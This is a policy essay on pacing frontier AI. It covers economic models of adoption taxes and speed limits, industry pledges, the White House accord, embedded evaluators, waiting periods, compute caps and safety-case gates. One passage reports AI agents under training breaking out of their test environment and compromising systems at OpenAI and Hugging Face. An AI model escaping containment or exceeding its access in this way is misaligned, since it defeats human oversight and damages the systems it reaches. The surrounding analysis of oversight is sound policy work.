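The result about uniform taxes is more robust. Taxing every sector at the same rate delays adoption but doesn't change the order in which sectors adopt. The firms with the least to lose still go first, even if their adoption could do society great harm. AI-written disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so the platforms would be among the first to adopt the technology when they should be among the last. A uniform tax can produce the best outcome only if the sectors where adoption is most dangerous to society are also those where it is most dangerous to the firms themselves.

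When the government can't tax the technology at a different rate in each sector, it can bar the most dangerous sectors from using it until a set date and let the others choose freely. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox. They prove that some version of it always improves on having no regulation, and that adding a uniform tax improves it further.

This supports part of the case for regulating uses of AI. Illinois's ban on AI therapists resembles a sandbox without an end date. The model also gives a reason not to rely on a capability limit alone, since that would slow every sector alike. But it probably understates the value of early use. Much of what people know about AI's harms comes from using it, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that this could justify trying AI in a few sectors first.

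### Jobs and gradual automation

There is a case for slowing adoption even if AI never causes a disaster. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) studies technologies that make everyone better off in the long run but hurt some workers in the meantime, because changing jobs takes time.

They fit their model to the automation of routine work in the United States, such as clerical and factory jobs. People who held routine jobs in 1985 had 16% slower wage growth by 2007 than similar workers. The model matches that figure when only 2.7% of the workers in automated jobs move to unaffected ones each year. At that rate, leaving retirement aside, half of them would move in about 26 years.

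Lehr and Restrepo estimate that the best policy would have been a tax of 7.5% to 10% on automation technologies between 1985 and 1995, phased out afterward. Automation lowered the affected workers' welfare by 1% to 3%, but with the tax their welfare would have risen by up to 1%. Other workers, who gained about 8% from automation, would have gained one or two percentage points less.

The tax slows the fall of wages in the threatened jobs while people find other work. Paying the affected workers directly would be better, but governments have trouble telling them apart from people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

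Taxing automation has very different effects from slowing its invention. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, welfare falls by 0.42% when the technology improves 50% more slowly and there is no tax. Both policies protect wages for a while. But a small tax barely reduces output and raises money that the government can hand back, while slower progress reduces output from the start and raises nothing. If the government has set the tax correctly, faster technological progress always increases welfare in the model.

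Someone who worries mainly about jobs should want to limit the pace of adoption and leave the pace of capabilities alone. The main doubt is whether AI resembles the automation of routine jobs. Displaced clerks in the model can eventually move to work that machines haven't automated. If AI automates that work too, moving won't help them, and estimates from 1985 to 2007 could be far too optimistic.

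### Models that test the argument

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator can see the firm's scale and that the firm has no competitors at home or abroad. Other models relax some of these assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies three companies racing each other. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can limit both danger and delay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two rivals would slow down without a government making them.

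| Model | Which pace | Cost of delay | Hidden scale | Racing firms | Rivals abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Either | Yes | No | No | No |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Adoption | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Adoption | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gan, on racing | Capability | Only to the companies | No | Three | No |
| Gan, on ceilings | Capability | Yes, with estimates | Lists what a regulator must see | No | As a fixed deadline |
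| Fudenberg and Koh | Capability | Only to the companies | Secrecy between rivals | Two | Possibly |

### The cost of delay

In the worked example, starting small leaves society 9 worse off if the technology is good and 108 better off if it is bad. Weighted by probability, the loss is 7.2 and the gain is 21.6, so starting small is better. But if the chance that the technology is bad is below 1 in 13, or about 8%, going to full scale at once is better. People who think AI is very probably safe can therefore accept the whole model and still reject the limit.

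Gan's paper on ceilings estimates the cost of delaying capability gains. Its scenario starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that beats top experts at nearly every intellectual task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one policy, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops at the usual speed while putting any spare computing power into more safety research. This cuts the risk to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a milder version of the policy costs 4.1%.

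*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) helps assess whether such a price is reasonable. By the values Jones uses, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head. In most of the scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI is justified even if future generations count for nothing. Jones studies spending rather than delay, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a costly delay could be worthwhile if it removed even a percentage point or two of existential risk.

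A speed limit might not remove any risk. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in use, which accumulates month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, so people are exposed to each model for longer. Delay reduces the total risk only if safety research makes enough progress in the meantime, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of that research provides.

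### A regulator who can't see the scale

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem applies to a regulator who doesn't know what the firm knows, but only if the regulator can see what the firm is doing. In the worked example, the firm gains 1.8 by secretly going to full scale. If the regulator catches one cheat in ten, the fine has to exceed 18 to deter this, which is nearly two years of the technology's full benefits.

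This is a serious problem for capability limits, since companies use new models internally before they release them. Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe under six rules. Some would require the regulator to know how a company divides its computing power. A cap on monthly risk would require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

Fudenberg and Koh show that secrecy also makes voluntary restraint harder. In their model, a company learns about its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed lag. When the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only if the lag is short enough, because a long lag lets a company build up a large lead before anyone responds. Telling rivals about internal capabilities could therefore slow the race even without a cap. California's quarterly summaries wouldn't do this because they're confidential.

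### Several companies at once

Competition strengthens the case for a speed limit but makes a limit on only one company much less useful. In Gan's racing model, three competing companies complete in 18 months the development that would take 69 months under a common rule. The chance of catastrophe is 75% when they race and about 4% under the rule. Each company wants to win the market and considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way.

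The 18 months is an assumption, since Gan sets the strength of competition so that the companies race at that speed. The 69 months depends on the same disputed scenario. The direction of the result matters more than these figures, and other models produce results in the same direction. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. They find that if the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In addition, splitting an industry's resources among more companies shifts some of those resources from safety to speed.

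Fudenberg and Koh work out when a penalty is necessary. Let *g* be the speed at which safety improves, as a fraction of the maximum speed of development. Let *a* be how strongly a company's profits rise with its own progress, and *b* how strongly they fall with its rival's progress. Let *h* be the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster.

- If *h* is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), lasting restraint breaks down, because racing pays even when both companies do it.
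- If *h* lies between that value and (1 − *g*)*a*, racing and restraint are both stable. Each company slows down if it expects the other to.
- If *h* is above (1 − *g*)*a*, restraint is stable and all-out racing isn't, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

In one example, *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. A danger of 0.9 falls between them, where trust could replace a penalty. But each company in the model counts only its own lost profits, so a danger too small to restrain the companies could still be far too large for everyone else.

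### Rivals abroad

A national speed limit doesn't bind foreign companies, so Gan represents the foreign rival as a deadline. The AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so the regulator can add about 12 months to the 18 that development takes at full speed before the rival catches up.

In Gan's scenario, without any safety work, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If all computing power went to that research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

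The rival in Gan's model also never reacts, whereas a real one might respond by speeding up or slowing down. Ordinary investment theory predicts that people wait when uncertainty is great, yet the United States and China are both accelerating. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan explains this as a race in which each country tries to get ahead despite the danger. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the two countries, which would mean that restraint is possible if both believe the danger is high enough. Otherwise, a national speed limit can safely last only as long as the country's lead.

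## Company pledges and the White House accord

No country limits how fast companies may improve their AI models, so the first attempts to control the pace in 2026 came from the industry. Employees published a letter in July, chief executives made promises in September, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November.

### The letter, the incident and the essay

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. About a quarter signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day. The total later reached 1,171.

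The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, so that people could slow it if they needed to. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet or say what the tools should be. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the government had already held up several models. Anthropic had suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6. The employees wanted a way to slow development rather than hold back products.

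Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke out of their test environment and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but engineers who noticed some of the activity in May didn't understand its significance until an audit in July.

This incident was one of two reasons that Amodei gave in September for slowing down. The other was the apparent acceleration of AI research. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents with greater abilities could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The essay proposed three steps:

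1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

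The first step doesn't slow anything by itself. Its purpose is to let outsiders check whether companies keep any later promise to slow down.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details still needed work. All four leaders agreed that AI was moving too fast, but only Amodei and Altman promised anything specific, and nobody proposed a rate.

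*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both already reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

### What embedded evaluators can see

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with roughly an employee's access inside an AI company. Anthropic explains in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that these evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff. They could therefore check, for example, whether a company waited as long as it had promised before starting a training run, which would be hard to find out by testing only finished models.

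Anthropic has begun using independent evaluators. In September, the consultancy Accenture agreed to evaluate its models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had received employee-like access and that SecureBio was also working as an evaluator. METR's six-person team uses Anthropic's equipment and offices (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). OpenAI has promised to do the same. Google and Meta haven't gone that far, but early in the year both joined OpenAI and Anthropic in a pilot that gave METR access to the companies' most capable internal models (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

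Outside reviewers have already found flaws that a company missed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

In November, METR published its first review with the new access, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with capability pace. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator of capability pace would need this kind of information.

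Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning, though. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Governing pace in public is hard because the best evidence of how a laboratory is speeding up may also help its rivals do the same. An earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) appeared without redactions, but it relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company had the right to veto publication.

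Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it's too early to talk mainly about verification. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are so imprecise that nobody can prove or disprove them. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, and independent scientists could judge the investigators' work.

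*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It refuses cash from these companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges considers a form of payment. Anthropic can also revoke METR's access whenever it likes. The November review is some evidence that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic, but it doesn't change Anthropic's power to revoke access.

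Embedded evaluators also can't order a company to stop. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors work for an authority that can give banks orders. If METR's six employees decided that a training run was dangerous, they could warn Anthropic's managers and publish whatever the company didn't redact, but the run would continue unless Anthropic chose to stop it.

### The White House accord

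On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that runs to two pages including the signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft and the Chinese developers didn't sign.

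Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risk that it hacks other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
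- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The first layer applies during training, earlier than most duties in the state laws. But the accord contains no deadlines, penalties or limits on pace. A company could double the speed of its research and still comply, as long as it had the four layers in place. If the outside auditor finds a problem, members of the company's own board are responsible for getting it fixed.

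It's also unclear how much the internal layers would have helped in the summer, because an internal team's warnings are useful only if executives listen to them. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before the first break-ins and that executives had dismissed them (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

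The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves room for laws later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Sacks's view prevails, the accord could make a binding limit less likely, because politicians can cite it as proof that the industry has the problem under control.

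### Anthropic's delays

Two months later, Anthropic went further on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.

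The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This is an experiment, but it addresses recursive self-improvement more directly than anything in the accord or the state laws because it restricts how a company uses a model internally.

These steps are small, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. They may be mainly useful as a demonstration. Amodei, who heads the company that has promised the most, evidently doesn't think promises are enough, because he proposed these steps together with an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier as a whole.

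### What makes pledges fragile

A company that slows down alone can lose its lead without making anyone safer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as the industry's view in July, when Altman was already discussing the "need" to slow down. A pledge also doesn't bind companies that haven't made it, such as Moonshot in China.

Computing contracts and investors add to the pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years. A company with commitments that large needs revenue to match, and it is likely to lose revenue if customers move to a competitor's better model. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay going public until it could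 "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that public shareholders might make those decisions harder. Basu reported that OpenAI was at the same time seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return.

AI companies that agree to slow down together may violate American antitrust law, which generally treats an agreement between competitors to limit output much like an agreement to fix prices. Good intentions don't necessarily make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to cheap, unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected that justification.

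How antitrust law applies depends on what the companies agree to. A common method for testing whether models can hack would probably be acceptable, since industries often set technical standards together. A promise by every company to hold back its next model for three months looks much more like a limit on output. The regular meetings under the accord could produce shared safety tests fairly easily, but agreeing on a shared timetable would be legally risky.

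Constantin reported that Amodei wants a waiver from US antitrust law so that companies can coordinate, and that in Europe there is nobody to ask for one. The European Union's ban on anticompetitive agreements explicitly covers those that limit "technical development". It allows exceptions for agreements whose benefits reach consumers, but since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify.

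A waiver would let companies lawfully agree to slow down, but they could also use the agreement to save money, keep prices high or shut out smaller rivals, and outsiders would struggle to tell these motives from caution. If a public body ordered the slowdown instead, companies would not need a private agreement, because each would be obeying the law.

### Who can say no?

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer three useful questions for testing pledges like these: who inside a company can stop a dangerous decision, who outside can stop it, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A satisfactory answer to each includes the name of the person responsible for the decision, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop that somebody has used or tested. If a company has never stopped anything, it should say so.

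The accord does badly on this test. Six executives signed it, but it doesn't make any of them responsible for a particular decision, and it contains no deadlines, specific numbers or requirement to stop. Anthropic's training delay does much better. Amodei announced it personally, and the company has held back a training run. The delay also has a set length and end date. But it establishes only who inside the company can say no. Nobody outside can extend the delay if the safety work isn't finished in January.

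Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies publish, for every generation of models, how long the model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review that it had defined in advance. Suppose a company builds a model every three months and each review takes four. After a year it has built four models, and a single team reviewing them in order has finished at most three reviews. The comparison would show that the company was starting new models before anyone had finished checking the old ones. It wouldn't show that any model was dangerous, since a long review can still be a bad one. Companies could manipulate both numbers, so an outside supervisor should eventually measure the times.

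A company could publish these numbers next week without slowing down, revealing how its models work or asking its competitors for permission. This is the best argument for voluntary action. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older mechanisms of control and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. For example, before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks examined one another through their clearing house, and legal supervision came later. The sample probably makes voluntary rules look more successful than they were, because people remember the ones that lasted.

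Amodei thinks one company's example can also spread through hiring. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says rivals almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this a few times. This "race to the top" works best for the leading company, but Amodei admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

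The next step after publication would be a contract that lets an outside supervisor block specified actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying supervisors from a common fund, so that no laboratory pays its own. A contract needs no new law, and Anthropic could give METR the power to stop training by adding it to their arrangement. But a company that signed alone would lose time to its rivals whenever the supervisor blocked an action, and it could decline to renew the contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore expect that a lasting power to stop AI companies will need legislation.

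## Waiting periods, compute caps and safety tests

A law that lets someone slow AI companies has to specify what that person may limit. By late 2026, people had proposed three main tools. A waiting period bars a company from using a new model in its own capability research for a fixed time. A compute cap limits how much computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. A safety-case gate bars a company from training or using a model until outsiders accept a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

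In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and that it's much easier to endorse the idea than to defend any of the flawed mechanisms for doing it. Waiting periods, compute caps and safety tests all have serious flaws, but they fail in different ways.

### Waiting periods

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. During that time, a developer couldn't use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models. This would give people time to study each model before it helped build its successor. The developer could still test the model and use it for safety work during the wait, and the rule wouldn't stop it from selling the model.

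Someone has to decide how large a jump in capability triggers the wait. That's hard when the error range on the best index covers several months of progress. A company could also make ten small improvements, none large enough to trigger the wait on its own. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) deals with this by comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so small improvements add up.

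The same proposal describes how an auditor could check the dates. During training, the developer regularly saves versions of the model and sends the auditor a hash of each one. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so the developer can't swap in another version later. The waiting period starts when the developer sends the hash.

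annawang would begin with 10 days and possibly raise the wait to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early to deal with a specific incident. The company could also keep training the model during the wait. If the wait blocked further training as well, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would pile up until training resumed.

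A hash identifies the model but doesn't show what the company does with it. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes several ways to cheat. A company could run the restricted model on computers the auditor doesn't know about. It could do research with the version it sells to the public and bring the results back in. It could also use a competitor's newest model. Unless the rule covers purchased models, company A has to wait 60 days to use its own model in research, while company B can buy access to that model on the first day.

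*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), by two members of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, discusses one way to close this gap. It distinguishes waits that apply only inside the company from "uniform" waits, which also delay release. A uniform wait stops competitors from using the model early, but customers also have to wait for it.

A simpler rule is based on a model's age. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least a set time earlier, perhaps nine months. The auditor then checks a date instead of judging whether one model is significantly better than another.

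### How much time a wait would buy

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where people can no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and only if the company made no progress while waiting. He also suspects that six generations may be far too many.

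In practice the company would continue its research with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let it work twice as fast. In 14 days with the old model, the company would do work that takes 7 days with the new one, so the wait would delay it by 7 days. More generally, if research runs at speed *v* with the old model and *u* with the new one, a wait of *w* days delays research by *w*(1 − *v*/*u*) days. Over six generations, the total delay would be 42 days if each model doubled the speed of research, and about 17 days if each made it only 25% faster.

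The formula also shows that a waiting period works best when the jumps between models are large, which is when recursive self-improvement would be most worrying. A company loses almost nothing by waiting if its new model is hardly better than the last one, but it loses more as the jumps get larger. In this respect, Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor, is a good one.

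The AI Futures Project has estimated these delays with a detailed forecasting model. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) assumes that a 60- to 90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in an AI model. Lifland calls this assumption generous. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Their figures are in the last column.

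| Rule | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and the project stresses how uncertain they are. The two sets of estimates look consistent, but this is weak support for either, because both use the same forecasting model and would share its mistakes. The delays can be longer than a single wait because the losses from successive models accumulate, but they are much shorter than the sum of the waits because, as Gould and Bostock explain, the best model already in use is only slightly behind the newest one.

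Delaying a training run has even less effect. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial". The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the delay gains only two or three days, which Lifland considers slightly too low. Both could be right. Six weeks without a new model may cost Anthropic a lot of money, but its researchers keep running experiments and can use their discoveries once training starts. Lifland calls this build-up of unused methods a "software overhang" and warns that it could cause a sudden burst of progress when training resumes.

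In September, Amodei hoped that pacing would add a year or two before AI reached critical capabilities. A 60-day wait would fall well short of that. By Gould and Bostock's figures, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days when the wait lasts 14 days, and by 2.1 days when it lasts 60. Even if that ratio fell no further for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. Achieving the delay Amodei hoped for would therefore depend largely on the agency's power to extend the wait.

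Häggström's more basic objection is that slowing down isn't enough. When Amodei first called for pacing, Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver doesn't know where the edge is, and ought to stop rather than slow to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. Häggström also blames Amodei for refusing to adopt the longer waits until competitors do, arguing that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that.

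This is a strong objection to the 14-day wait, which is short and which nobody outside Anthropic can extend. It's weaker against slowing down in general, because a slow enough pace leaves time to see a danger and stop. Whether a 90-day wait is long enough depends on whether testing would reveal a dangerous model in that time, which nobody knows, and on whether someone could then keep the company from using it.

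### Compute caps

A compute cap could provide more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), also of the AI Futures Project, propose limiting the share of computing power that a company uses for capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. In such an explosion, AI would speed up AI research so much that years of progress would take months or less. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to adopt a more durable policy.

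Nothing has to happen to trigger the cap. It applies from a set date whatever the models can do, so the regulator doesn't have to measure capability or danger before acting. What the regulator does have to measure is how each company uses its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe the procedure in a longer version of the proposal:

1. The company logs every job on its computers, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long.
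2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and classifies each job as capability research or something else.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as something else.
4. An outside auditor verifies the figures.

In the proposal's illustration, the share of computing power a company uses for capability research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share it uses to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. The share for research that doesn't improve capabilities, such as some safety work, rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed computing power goes to serving customers, so a cap on the pace of capability progress could speed up adoption.

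Classifying the jobs is the hardest step. A researcher who studies why a model cheats on programming tests is doing safety research, but the work may also make the model better at programming. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that many cases are borderline. Lifland and colleagues suggested a rule in August that avoids some of these arguments. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results of that research. They would then have little reason to disguise capability research as safety work, because competitors could read the results.

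Dean and Larsen worry most about two loopholes, misclassified work and computing power outside the company's accounts. A developer could label a capability experiment as safety research, or have another company run it. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could keep the error around 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of the company's total computing power, a developer that reports using 15%, the most the cap allows, could really be using 21%, which is 40% over the cap.

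A company could use hidden computers to break either a waiting period or a ban on training runs. Lifland therefore wants verified accounts of computing power whichever policy a government chooses. Companies could start publishing these accounts before any law limits their research, which would also show whether auditors can verify them.

### Does a cap miss better algorithms?

A common objection to limits on computing power is that they do not account for algorithmic progress. If researchers find a method that trains an equally good model with half the computing power, a limit on the size of training runs becomes half as strict. Larsen and Dean's cap is harder to escape this way because it also covers the experiments that researchers use to find better methods.

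How much a compute cap helps depends on how much computing power AI research experiments need. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, find the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. In that case, a cap would slow progress considerably. But researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases. If AI learns to do this well, a company under a cap could keep improving its algorithms quickly.

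AI systems that do research also need computing power, but a cap might leave enough to run a great many of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Fifteen per cent of that computing power could still support hundreds of thousands, even if experiments used some of it. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers today.

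Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research spending goes to human researchers, to experiments and to running AI researchers. A regulator would need these figures to predict how much a compute cap would slow a company.

A percentage cap also loosens as a company buys more chips. Going from 64% to 15% cuts the computing power for capability research by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total computing power doubles every year, capability research is back to its original amount in about two years. If better algorithms also double what each chip can achieve every year, that takes about one year. These growth rates are illustrative, but they show why a cap might need tightening to keep the same effect. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover 2026), a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, mentions a fixed limit as another option,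 such as 10% of the computing power a company was using at the end of 2026. Buying chips wouldn't loosen that limit, although better algorithms still would.

The extra safety may not be worth the delay. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that can take computing power for safety research from its customers or from capability research. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, reduces the chance to 51% without delaying any new capability. With the same limit on customers' losses, the best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

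This result suggests that a government should care what companies do with the computing power a cap frees. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, customers get most of it, while Gan's rule moves computing power from customers to safety work. But a 51% chance of catastrophe is still appalling, and the result depends on how productive safety research turns out to be, so it isn't a good reason to rule out slower development.

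### Safety-case gates

A safety-case gate is meant to assess danger directly, whereas waiting periods and compute caps limit things related to it. Before a company trains or uses a model that might be dangerous, it has to convince outside reviewers that the model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. If it can't, it has to stop until it has dealt with their concerns. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial releases, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.

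According to *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman similarly called for a ceiling on AI capabilities that would be set relative to human abilities and move over time. A developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going further, rather than wait for a fixed period.

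A gate could use a numerical standard, such as Lifland and colleagues' example of requiring each company to keep existential risk below 1% a month. That would be very permissive, since 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year. The larger problem is that nobody can measure such a risk directly. Reviewers would have to infer it from tests of the model, evidence about the company's security and monitoring, and their own judgment of how AI systems might fail.

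METR's review in May accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its evidence. Deciding whether to let a model through a gate could be awkward in a case like this. Companies would have little reason to produce better evidence if they could pass with a poorly supported conclusion whenever reviewers agreed with it. But a stricter gate would sometimes stop a model that the reviewers think is safe.

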